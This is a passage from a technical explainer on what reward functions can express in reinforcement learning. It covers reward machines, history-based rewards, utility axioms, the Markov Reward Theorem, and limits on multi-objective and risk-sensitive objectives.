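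An optimal policy for the expanded environment then determines an optimal policy for the original problem, and standard algorithms can find it.

How much history the label must include depends on exactly what the designer wants, and ordinary instructions often don't specify this. Bacchus and colleagues list several readings of "achieve G". If the agent should earn a reward at every step on which G holds, the original state is enough. If it should earn a reward only the first time, the label must show whether G has already held. If it should earn at most one reward every k steps, the label must include a counter.

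Bacchus and colleagues say that finding a good expansion of the state space by hand takes "considerable cleverness", particularly if the designer wants to keep it small. So in their method, the designer writes the rewarded behaviour as a formula in a logic of past events, and an algorithm constructs the expanded states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) also pairs each state with a formula and updates the formula as the agent moves between states.

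### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that keeps a record of past events and uses it to determine the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of machine states, an initial machine state, a set of terminal ones and two rules. One rule determines the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred. The other assigns a reward function to each machine state. The designer chooses which events to track, such as "picked up coffee" or "reached the office", and a separate labelling function identifies which of them occur on each transition in the environment.

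Their running example is a robot that should bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state we can call "no coffee" and moves to "carrying coffee" when the robot picks some up. In that second state, reaching the office ends the task with a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the task with a reward of 0. No other event changes the machine's state or brings a reward. The same office square therefore brings a reward only if the robot has coffee.

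Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the reward becomes Markov once each environment state is paired with the reward machine's current state. Every policy on these pairs has the same expected return as it has with the reward machine. A machine with five states makes "always move in the same direction" expressible, using one state for "no direction yet" and one for each direction. On the 10 by 10 grid this gives 500 pairs, but the robot can reach only 401 of them, because "no direction yet" occurs only on its start square.

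The size of the expanded environment depends on the task. If the agent must visit ten items in a fixed order, the machine needs eleven states to record how many it has visited, and a grid of 100 squares grows to 1,100 pairs of square and machine state. If the agent may visit the items in any order, the machine has to record which ones remain, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and the grid grows to 102,400 pairs. Learning can offset part of this growth, because the machine specifies what reward a single move would have earned in every machine state. The algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced for reward machines uses this to update its estimates for every machine state from one experience.

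A reward machine with one state can represent any Markov reward. With more states, it can represent a reward that depends on history only through a finite number of patterns that can each be described by a regular expression (a standard notation for patterns in sequences). Abel and Ho therefore place reward machines above Markov reward in their table of languages for goals.

A finite machine cannot keep an unbounded count. Suppose the agent should do A any number of times and then do B exactly as often. If a machine has k states, then among any k + 1 different numbers of A's, two must leave it in the same state. Its later rewards can't depend on which of the two occurred, so it must give the wrong reward in at least one case. But two states are enough to record whether the agent has done A an odd or an even number of times. And if episodes have a maximum length, the count is bounded, so a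 finite machine can track it, although it may need many states.

### Noisy rewards and richer languages

The 2021 theorem and ordinary reward machines both assume that the reward is not random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) replaces the fixed number that the machine produces with a probability distribution. In the paper's example, an agent must find equipment, then find gold or platinum, and bring it to a market. The machine records how far the agent has got, and the final reward varies with the purity of the ore and the market price.

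Noise makes the machine harder to learn from experience, but it does not let a designer express more tasks that compare policies. The value of a policy is an expectation, so we can replace each random reward with its average without changing any value. Corazza and colleagues similarly prove that two stochastic machines lead to the same optimal policy if the machines' rewards have the same averages after every sequence of events.

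Donnelly and colleagues address the limit on counting by writing tasks in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which engineers use to check whether a running program follows a specification. A specification in this language can store and compare numbers, so it can express "as many B's as A's" however many A's there are. They then pair the environment's state with the monitor's current state. The monitor can have infinitely many states, in which case the standard convergence guarantees no longer apply to tabular learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each state. Their experiments use tasks that need only finitely many monitor states.

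In one of these experiments, the letter A displayed a number between 1 and 10, and the agent later had to reach the letter D that many times. Donnelly and colleagues compared their method with counting reward automata, which are reward machines with added counters. Both methods learned the task for numbers up to 3, but only theirs succeeded for larger ones. Donnelly and colleagues had defined the counting automata only for numbers up to 3, a limit they describe as arbitrary, so the result is weak evidence about which method can represent more. It does show that a designer who can use variables doesn't have to list every number in advance.

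### What the reward depends on

A designer may also be able to express a task by letting the reward depend on more of the information already available. In the example for Theorem 4.7, an agent should take action 1 in place A and action 2 in place B, but the two actions have opposite effects in two environments. A reward for taking the right action in each place works in both environments, but no reward on the state alone does.

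Letting the reward depend on the next state instead of the action would not help. In both environments the agent can stay or move, and the only difference is which action does which. A reward that depends only on the agent's current and next states therefore makes the same route best in both, but the agent should settle in A in one environment and in B in the other.

Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for other Markov rewards, and an example that is not in their paper confirms this for policy orderings. Suppose an agent starts at random in A or B and takes one action, after which the episode ends. Action 1 is right in both places. Alice ranks the policy with no mistakes highest, the two policies with one mistake equally, and the policy with two mistakes lowest.

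Let p be the probability of A, and let x and y be the amounts of reward that the agent loses by a mistake in A and in B. The two policies with one mistake tie only if

px = (1 − p)y.

If p is 1/2 in one environment and 1/3 in the other, the reward must satisfy x = y in the first and x = 2y in the second. Alice can satisfy either condition alone, but both hold only when x and y are 0, and then mistakes carry no penalty. So no Markov reward realizes this ordering in both environments, even one that depends on the state, the action and the next state.

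### When the designer cannot choose the state

The repairs so far have assumed that Alice can add anything to the state, but a robot's sensors may prevent this. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) mentions missing features and partly observable states among the reasons why rewards depend on history, and argues that tasks with such rewards are "more the norm" in practice than Markovian ones. A record can preserve an event that the sensors register when it happens, but the agent can't build that record if they never register it. In that case, the agent may be unable to tell which behaviour is right even if the designer knows about the event and uses it in the reward.

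*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses an exact condition for when a reward machine supplies enough memory. Given the current observation, machine state and action, the rest of the history must not improve predictions of the next observation and reward. This is more demanding than making the reward Markov, because the machine state must also supply any information about how the environment will change that is missing from the observation.

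Alice may also not know how Bob represents the state, a problem that Abel and colleagues leave to future work. Many learning agents are neural networks that can carry information from one step to the next. They may form a suitable record without the designer's help, but this depends on the network. In one of Malegaonkar and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error. Each wrong step reset its position but not the path, so it had to remember what it had found. With the same reward for success and the same bonus for exploring, the average success rate was 63% for one type of network with memory, 34% for another, 17% for a third and 0% for a network without memory.

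The ranking of the networks also depended on the task. Two older types of network, which had done poorly on the invisible path, learned to reproduce a sequence of ten symbols in reverse. RetNet did not, although it had reached 56% on the path with the same bonus. A designer therefore can't assume that a learner whose architecture has memory will retain the relevant part of the past.

Finally, Alice may be able to store the entire history but have too many possible histories to learn from. An agent that treats each one as a separate state will almost never see the same state twice. A small record solves this by grouping histories together, but only if someone knows which differences between them matter.

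Corazza and colleagues try to learn the grouping from experience. Their agent starts with a provisional reward machine and adjusts or replaces it whenever the observed rewards contradict it. The method requires a known bound on how far noise can move a reward from its average, and it assumes the noise is never large enough to hide the difference between two rewards with different averages.

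## What reward over whole histories can represent

If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, Alice can convey almost any preference about what happens. Bowling and colleagues give a short construction that starts from a utility function u, which assigns a number to each finite history so that Alice prefers one history to another exactly when its number is higher. Actions can have uncertain results, so u must also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The utility of a lottery is the average of its histories' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and Alice must prefer whichever lottery has the higher average.

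### Paying for each change in utility

At each step, Alice pays Bob the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history. If h is the history so far and h·t is the same history followed by the transition t, the payment is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Suppose the utility is 0 at the start and 2 after one step, and the second step takes it to either 5 or −1. Bob gets 2 for the first step and then 3 or −3. His total is 5 or −1, which is the utility of the history he produced. The same holds at any length, because every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

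(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) = uₙ − u₀

With u₀ = 0, the total reward is uₙ. A policy's expected total reward is therefore the expected utility of the histories it produces, so Bob maximizes his reward by giving Alice what she prefers.

Discounting changes this sum. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 2 and 3 have a return of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. If another history, for example, reaches a utility of 4.8 in its first step and stays there, its return is 4.8, so Bob would choose it over the history that Alice values at 5. To correct for the discount, Alice divides the reward at step k by 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. The second reward becomes 3.33 or −3.33, discounting brings it back to 3 or −3, and the totals are again 5 and −1. The correction grows quickly, multiplying the reward by about 7.4 at step 20 and by about 34,000 at step 100. It works for any discount factor above 0. Bowling and colleagues don't need it,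 because they treat the discount as part of the representation and can set it to 1.

If every episode ends and Alice cares only about complete histories, she can choose any utilities for the unfinished ones. In the example, she could change the 2 to 0, so that Bob gets 0 for the first step and then 5 or −1. The total rewards stay the same, although Bob may learn more easily from one schedule of rewards than another.

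The history-based reward for the XOR example in the previous section is a case of this construction, with a utility of 1 for two-step histories that use each action once and 0 for the others. More generally, a history-based reward can realize any trajectory ordering without cycles, because Alice can assign each trajectory a number that fits its rank and give that number as the reward at the end.

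### Four axioms and a preference that breaks each

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a utility function exists if and only if preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. "Almost any preference" therefore means any preference over lotteries on finite histories that satisfies all four.

Below, A ≿ B means Alice likes A at least as much as B, and A ∼ B means she is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

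- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. Alice violates this if she finds two goods incomparable, such as an outcome that serves justice and one that serves mercy.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Alice violates this if she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. No three numbers can each be higher than the next all the way round a circle.
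- **Independence:** for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. Alice violates this if she would rather toss a coin between two equally good outcomes than have either for certain.
- **Continuity:** if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Alice violates this if she gives safety strict priority, so that no gain justifies even the smallest added chance of disaster.

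Incomparability differs from indifference. A slight improvement to one of two outcomes would make Alice prefer it if she were indifferent between them, but might not if she found them incomparable. The 2021 paper is more lenient because it allows partial orderings, so Alice may find a suitable reward even though her preferences have gaps. But the reward will also rank the pairs she left open, and Bob will act on that ranking.

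Preferring a coin toss violates independence, even though it seems reasonable. Suppose a robot has one ticket to give to either of two children, and Alice doesn't mind which child gets it. She may still want the robot to toss a coin, because that is fair. But the average of two equal utilities is the same utility, so the toss can't have a higher expected utility than giving the ticket to the first child. Her preference also gives her a reason to keep tossing, because once the coin picks the first child, she again faces a certain outcome that she likes less than a toss. Both problems disappear if the history includes the toss, because "the first child got the ticket after a fair toss" can then have a higher utility than "the first child got the ticket".

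*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states an axiom for strict priority, called Safety First. For any two lotteries p and q without disasters, and with d as the disaster, q must be better than the mixture εd + (1 − ε)p for every ε above 0, however good p is. If p is better than q, the mixture is better than q at ε = 0 and worse at every higher ε. No ε makes the two equally good, so continuity fails.

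A large penalty does not achieve the same thing. If p has a utility of 1, q has 0 and the disaster has −1,000,000, Alice should accept a one in two million chance of disaster to get p instead of q. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable chance but never reduces it to zero. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner published a theorem showing that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms can always be represented by lists of numbers, compared in the same way as words are ordered in a dictionary. In Alice's case, the first number measures safety, and the second matters only when two options tie on the first.

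In a particular environment, however, one number may be enough. Suppose that whenever two policies have different chances of disaster, those chances differ by at least 0.01, and that everything else contributes between 0 and 10 to expected utility. A penalty above 1,000 for disaster then always ranks the safer policy higher. The axiom rules out strict priority over all conceivable lotteries, but a finite environment with fixed-action policies produces only finitely many lotteries.

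With finitely many histories and no chance involved, a reward over whole histories can represent any preferences that are complete and transitive. Alice ranks the histories from worst to best and gives better ones higher rewards, with equal rewards for ties. If she also has to compare lotteries over histories, her preferences must satisfy independence and continuity too.

The numbers mean little beyond their order. If Alice prefers x to y and y to z, she can assign them 2, 1 and 0, or equally well 100, 1 and 0. An even chance of x or z has the same expected value as y under the first numbering, but a higher one under the second. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give this as the reason for starting from preferences over lotteries. Alice can then set the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. If she is indifferent between y and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the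 worst, y has a utility of 0.7.

### Preferences that are not about finite histories

The four axioms concern lotteries over finite histories, so the construction does not cover a preference that depends on anything else. One example is the 2021 paper's task that distinguishes two policies by what they would do in a state they never reach.

Even when the agent may reach every state, a preference can concern the policy and not the histories it produces. Change the XOR environment so that the agent starts in the left or the right state with equal probability, takes one action, and the episode ends. Alice still wants its policy to choose different actions in the two states. Each history now contains a single state and action, so a history-based reward is just a Markov reward. If L₁ and L₂ are the rewards for actions 1 and 2 on the left, and R₁ and R₂ are those on the right, then

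V(12) + V(21) = ½(L₁ + R₂) + ½(L₂ + R₁) = V(11) + V(22)

Policies 12 and 21 cannot both beat 11 and 22, because no single history shows whether the agent would have acted differently in the other state. But if Alice treats a long series of episodes as one history, she can compare what the agent did in both states and reward it accordingly.

History-based reward, like Markov reward, can't express Skalse and Abate's example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. In a game of fixed length, the value of a random policy is an average of the values of deterministic policies, and at least one of those values must be as high as the average. So Alice can't make the random policy the only optimal one, whatever part of the history she rewards.

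A third kind of preference depends on something no finite history can settle, such as whether a robot keeps returning to its charging station forever. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless trajectory as the limit of the utilities of its finite beginnings. Suppose Alice wants this limit to be 1 if the robot returns infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the robot keeps returning until the utility rises above 2/3, then stays away until it falls below 1/3, and repeats this forever. Each phase must end, because the utility would approach 1 if the robot kept returning and 0 if it stayed away. The robot therefore returns infinitely often, but the utility keeps moving between the two thresholds and has no limit. So no utility function on finite histories meets Alice's condition for every endless trajectory.

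Alice can get part of what she wants by giving a reward of 1, without discounting, each time the robot returns. A robot that keeps returning will eventually have a higher total than one that stops. But a robot that returns often will also have a higher total than one that returns rarely, although she has no preference between them.

### The assumption that a Markov reward adds

The payments u(h·t) − u(h) generally depend on the whole history. In what they call the Markov Reward Theorem, Bowling and colleagues identify the additional condition that makes a Markov reward sufficient. (Like the 2021 impossibility theorem, it is numbered 4.1 in its own paper.) Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, if and only if they have a utility function with u = 0 for the empty history and

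u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first transition and h is what follows it. The reward r(t) and the discount γ(t) depend only on t, and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1.

The fifth axiom requires that, for every transition t and all lotteries A and B over histories,

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

If γ(t) = 1, each side is a fair coin toss between A and B, with t before A on the left and before B on the right. Alice must be indifferent between the two sides, even if she much prefers A to B and t delays A.

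Taking the utility of both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives a simpler form:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same transition t before two possible futures A and B can shrink the difference between u(A) and u(B) by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t, but it can't reverse their order. The Markov formula follows when B is the empty history. Then u(B) = 0 and t·B = t, so u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), where u(t) is the reward r(t).

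"Each action exactly once" violates this axiom. Let A be taking action 2 on the right and B be taking action 1 there. If the agent has just taken action 1 on the left, Alice wants A to follow. Let t₁ be that first step. Then

γ(t₁)[u(A) − u(B)] = u(t₁·A) − u(t₁·B) > 0

so u(A) must be greater than u(B). If the agent has taken action 2 on the left instead, which we can call t₂, Alice wants B to follow:

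γ(t₂)[u(B) − u(A)] = u(t₂·B) − u(t₂·A) > 0

so u(B) must be greater than u(A). No non-negative discounts satisfy both conditions, even if γ(t₁) and γ(t₂) differ. A discount of 0 makes the left-hand side 0, when it has to be positive. Bowling and colleagues mention only the case that begins with action 1, but that case alone is consistent with the axiom, so the contradiction needs both.

The preference satisfies the other four axioms, since the utility of 1 or 0 given earlier represents it. The Markov restriction adds the assumption that the past never changes which future is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state a closely related assumption directly and call it memorylessness: Alice prefers A to B exactly when she prefers A to B after any given past. They argue that it is natural to judge the future from the present state alone if that state already contains everything needed to predict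 the future. XOR shows that the agent's present state can be enough to predict what each action will do without being enough to tell which action Alice wants.

Temporal γ-indifference is slightly stricter than memorylessness because γ(t) cannot exceed 1. Suppose a game has a token that doubles every later score. Picking up the token never changes which future is better, so memorylessness holds. But it doubles the differences between futures, which would require γ(t) = 2. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow any positive multiplier, so their formula covers the token.

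### Different discounts and eventual preference

Combining the Markov Reward Theorem with the 2021 theorem requires care because they treat discounting differently. The 2021 theorem uses one fixed discount factor, while the Markov Reward Theorem allows a different one for each transition, determined by Alice's preferences. For example, a discount factor of 0 on the last transition of an episode makes whatever follows irrelevant.

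Bowling and colleagues also rank policies differently, by comparing the histories that two policies have produced after n steps. They count the first policy as at least as good if, from some n onwards, Alice always likes its histories at least as much. Suppose the first policy earns 1 at every step and the second earns 100 at the first step and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, the second is ahead until step 100, when they tie, and the first is ahead from then on, so the first ranks higher. With a constant discount of 0.9, the first policy's return over the entire future is only 10, against 100 for the second.

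This rule leaves some policies unranked even though Alice's preferences over lotteries are complete. Suppose one policy's running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another's goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Neither stays ahead, so neither is eventually preferred.

### The price of remembering everything

With the telescoping construction, history-based reward removes the XOR failure that the 2021 paper found, and with it the failure for trajectory orderings. But preferences must still satisfy the four axioms, and history-based reward does not help with preferences about policies that no history reveals. It also has practical drawbacks.

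Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating the rewards generally requires a complete memory of the past, so an agent or outside observer with limited resources may be unable to calculate them. Some utility functions can't be computed at all, because there are more ways of assigning numbers to histories than there are computer programs.

Bob may need a complete memory too. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if Alice's preferences satisfy only the four axioms, each trajectory is a separate item with its own utility, and the best next action may depend on everything that came before. If her preferences are also memoryless, she needs only two numbers for each transition, and Bob can act well from the current state. On the nine squares with a dry floor, four moves from each of seven squares make 28 transitions, so 56 numbers are enough. An arbitrary utility function over sequences of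 20 moves may need up to 4²⁰ numbers, about 1.1 trillion.

After a million episodes, Bob would have tried fewer than one in a million of those sequences, so he can learn only if their utilities are connected, for example by the small record a reward machine keeps.

Subramani and colleagues find the same trade-off in their comparison of 17 ways to specify objectives. One of these, an arbitrary function from trajectories to numbers, is very expressive, but they say it is generally intractable to optimize. They conclude that none of the 17 is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques.

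### Whether such a broad language says anything

The opposite objection, familiar from debates about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals, is that a utility over histories can represent so much that it is uninformative. In a version from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which Grace (2021) describes in order to dispute his conclusion, any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximizes a function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about records of past behaviour: whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

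Shah concludes that an agent can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed in the ordinary sense. The LessWrong forum post *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls this reasoning "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

The objection succeeds against the claim that an agent maximizes some unspecified utility function over histories, because that claim excludes nothing if we know only what the agent did. The objection doesn't work against a particular utility function, which ranks histories in one specific way.

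The four policies in the XOR environment can be ranked without ties in 24 ways. A history-based reward can produce all 24, so Alice can express her ranking whichever it is. A Markov reward can produce only eight, because V(11) + V(22) must equal V(12) + V(21), which forces the best and worst policies to be on the same side of that equation. Bob can rule out the other 16 rankings if he learns that Alice's reward is Markov, but none if he learns only that it is history-based. Once Alice gives him a specific reward of either kind, he can rule out all but one.

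The axioms also constrain choices between lotteries, which the twitching example leaves out. Suppose Alice prefers x to y and y to z, and is indifferent between y and an even chance of x or z. She must then prefer a 60% chance of x and a 40% chance of z to having y for certain. She must also be indifferent between an even chance of x or y and a 75% chance of x with a 25% chance of z. An observer could find that her choices violate these requirements. She could avoid the violation by counting the circumstances of each choice as part of the outcome, as in the coin toss example, but the more often she does this, the less an observer can infer about her later choices from her earlier ones.

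Languages that can express the same goal can still differ in how easily people or programs work with it. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. The two are nearly equivalent, but the second may be better for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. They suggest comparing languages for goals by both what they can express and what they make easy. Markov reward is limited in what it can express, but it works with dynamic programming, a family of efficient methods that find good behaviour by computing each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. So Alice could reasonably choose a Markov reward over a history-based one when both express her goal.

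### Purposes that the axioms exclude

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan object that reward is too narrow. They argue that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and that anyone who does so should ask whether that is appropriate. One of the axioms, completeness, requires every pair of experiences to be comparable, but people may not be able to measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. A history-based reward removes only the fifth axiom, so this objection still applies.

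Their other example is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, in which many people's choices violate independence. Suppose you can have $1 million for certain, or a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. Now suppose the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people go for the $5 million. If we set the utility of nothing to 0, the first choice implies that

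0.11 · u($1 million) > 0.10 · u($5 million)

and the second implies the reverse. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

Ordinary caution about risk can satisfy all four axioms, so Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan's claim that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives is too broad. If Alice's utility is the square root of what Bob earns, she prefers a certain $49 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The certain amount has a utility of 7, and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. A history-based reward can represent this preference by giving Bob a reward equal to each change in the square root of his total earnings.

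Psychological evidence suggests that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that erratic behaviour in pursuit of a goal does not show that the goal itself is irrational. Their theorem presumes that the goal can be expressed rationally. Their reply answers the objection if Alice would correct her choices once someone pointed out the inconsistency, but not if, after reflection, she still finds two values incomparable or gives safety strict priority. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend that designers learn what each axiom requires and remain open to other languages for describing goals.

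## Results on several objectives, risk and possibility

The claim that reward cannot handle trade-offs, caution or several values at once combines three restrictions, which a designer can lift separately:

- The reward is one number. Alice could instead give Bob a list of numbers, such as one for safety and one for speed.
- The reward is Markov. Alice could let it depend on the history.
- A policy's score is its expected sum of rewards. Alice could instead subtract a penalty for variation, or judge a policy by the lowest of several expected sums.

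Skalse and Abate prove three theorems about what Markov reward cannot express: one on tasks with several objectives, one on caution and one on keeping options open. Each theorem assumes all three restrictions, so we have to lift them one at a time to find out which restriction causes a failure.

### Several objectives and fixed weights

Suppose Alice has several Markov rewards, R₁ to Rₖ, which share a discount factor and give policy π the values V₁(π) to Vₖ(π). A multi-objective task is a rule that ranks all policies, including random ones, using only these k values. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking in the same environment only if a weighted sum does:

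R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The weights are fixed numbers, which may be zero or negative.

The proof uses the fact that value is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If the ranking depends only on the k values, two policies that agree on all of them must tie under R. A linear function that stays constant whenever k others do must be a weighted sum of those k, plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

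The shared discount factor matters because objectives with different discount factors can't always be combined into one Markov reward. Suppose Bob stays in one state and repeatedly chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1 discounted by 0.9 per step, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 discounted by 0.5 per step. Over the first three steps, action 1 is worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and action 2 is worth 2, 1 and 0.5. Bob should take action 2 twice and action 1 from then on. Under any Markov reward, always taking one of the two actions is at least as good as switching, but a reward that depends on the step number can make switching better. Skalse and Abate credit the general point to a 2022 paper by Silviu Pitis and colleagues.

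Developers do use fixed weights. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents, which are AI systems that look things up before answering. The reward is the answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so a perfect answer always earns more than one that scores 0. But the answer's score does not have strict priority, because an answer that scores 0.6 with full progress earns 0.85, more than an answer that scores 0.8 with no progress.

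Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four rules that are not weighted sums. Each has exceptions in which the rule becomes trivial:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By V₁, then by V₂ among ties, and so on | All rewards that distinguish between policies rank them the same way or in exact reverse |
| Worst-off | By the lowest value | The same reward gives the lowest value for every policy |
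| Thresholds | By how many values reach their targets | For each target, all policies reach it or none do |
| Constraint | By V₁ until it reaches a limit, then by V₂ | All policies reach the limit, none do, or both rewards rank policies the same way |

The robot with one ticket for two children shows why three of these rules fail. If it gives the ticket to the first child with probability p, the children's values are p and 1 − p. A Markov reward of x for choosing the first child and y for choosing the second gives the policy a value of px + (1 − p)y, which is a straight line in p. The worst-off score rises until p = 0.5 and then falls, so no straight line matches it. If Alice wants the second child to have the best possible chance while the first has at least 0.6, the best p is 0.6, but a straight line can only have a unique maximum at p = 0 or p = 1. A threshold of 0.6 for the first child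 divides policies into two groups, with ties within each, but a sloping line takes infinitely many values and a flat one takes only one.

Suppose the robot can also keep the ticket, and the first child has strict priority over the second. Alice must set a reward y above 0 for giving the second child the ticket, or that child would not count at all. But a robot that gives the first child the ticket with probability q, and otherwise keeps it, must rank above one that always gives it to the second. If x is the reward for giving it to the first child, qx must exceed y for every q above 0, which no finite x achieves. Without random policies, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 put the three fixed choices in this example in the right order.

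Skalse and Abate require the reward to match the whole ranking of policies. If Alice cares only about the best policy, she can handle strict priority in any given finite environment by making the lower-priority weights small enough, and the threshold by rewarding the robot for always choosing the first child. The worst-off and constraint rules are harder, because their best policies here are random and no Markov reward makes a random policy the only optimal one.

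### When a record of the past helps

Giving the ticket to the first child has values (1, 0), and giving it to the second has values (0, 1). Under the worst-off rule, each policy scores 0, while an even mixture of the two scores 0.5. As with the coin toss in the previous section, no expected utility can rank the mixture above both policies, so a history-based reward can't express this rule either.

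The result changes if Alice applies the minimum to each trajectory instead of to the expected values. Suppose the robot hands out two tickets, one after the other:

| Policy | Expected tickets per child | Smaller of the two expectations | Expected value of the smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give both to the first child | 2 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss once and give both to the winner | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
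| Toss separately for each ticket | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Give one to each | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

A history-based reward can produce the last column by giving 1 at the end if each child has a ticket. It cannot produce the second-to-last column, because tossing once is an even mixture of two policies that each score 0. Subramani and colleagues list these two kinds of objective separately in their comparison. In the "inner" kind, Alice applies a function to each trajectory's returns and then takes the expectation, while in the "outer" kind she takes the expectations first and then applies the function.

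Skalse and Abate suggest, as an intuition for their result, that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. This intuition explains the last column, where a robot that has given the first child a ticket should give the next ticket to the second child. But it does not fit their formal definition, which uses expected values. For any policy with memory, some random policy without memory has the same expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. The two policies therefore have the same expected values under every Markov reward, so memory never improves the smaller of two expected values.

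Constraints on an average also defeat history-based reward. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small two-action environment, and their idea of an autonomous taxi makes it easier to follow. Suppose the taxi should save as much energy as possible while being at most ten minutes late on average, and it has three routes:

- Route A saves 1 unit of energy and is 10 minutes late.
- Route B saves 4 units and is 15 minutes late.
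- Route C saves nothing and is on time.

Alice prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But an even mixture of B and C saves 2 units and stays within the limit, at 7.5 minutes late on average, while an even mixture of A and C saves only 0.5. Mixing both options with C therefore reverses her preference, which violates independence. Her preferences also violate continuity. She ranks A above C and C above B, but adding even a tiny chance of B to A breaks the limit, so no mixture of A and B is exactly as good as C. (Bowling and colleagues' example for continuity contains a slip, because one outcome has to break the limit there but satisfy it in their example for independence.) If Alice instead gives no credit for any single trip more than ten minutes late, a history-based reward can express that.

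The expected sum is what prevents a reward from expressing the worst-off and constraint rules. One number per policy can represent either ranking if that number need not be an expectation. Strict priority cannot be represented even this way. Suppose some numbering of policies matched it in the example where the robot may keep the ticket. For each chance q that the first child gets the ticket, Alice prefers that the second child gets it otherwise, rather than the robot keeping it, so there is a gap between the numbers for those two policies. Gaps for different q cannot overlap, because Alice always prefers a higher q. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that is in no other gap. This would require at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1, but there are fewer.

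### Caution about the total

A history-based reward can represent the cautious utility from the previous section, the square root of Bob's total earnings. A Markov reward can also represent it for a single isolated choice. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. Alice can set the reward to the square root of each payoff, so that the 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66 on average.

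But suppose Bob already has 100 when he reaches the choice. Taking the 5 gives a utility of √105, about 10.25, while the gamble gives the average of √111 and √100, about 10.27, so the gamble is now better. The best action depends on what Bob has already earned, so the Markov restriction causes this failure.

Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk is more general. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns under two Markov rewards with the same discount factor of at least 0.5. If they put all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

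G₁ = a + bG₂, with b > 0.

The two returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant, so no Markov reward turns the return into its square root, its logarithm or any other standard risk-averse utility.

An example with γ = 0.5 shows why. Suppose three actions in one state give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Taking the action with reward 1 once and then the action with reward 0 forever gives a return of 1, and so does taking the action with reward 0.5 forever. If a second reward function gives 0, x and 1 for the same actions, it must preserve this tie, so 2x = 1 and x = 0.5. With any discount factor of at least 0.5, sequences of the lowest and highest rewards can reach every return between the lowest and highest possible, so such a tie fixes every intermediate reward.

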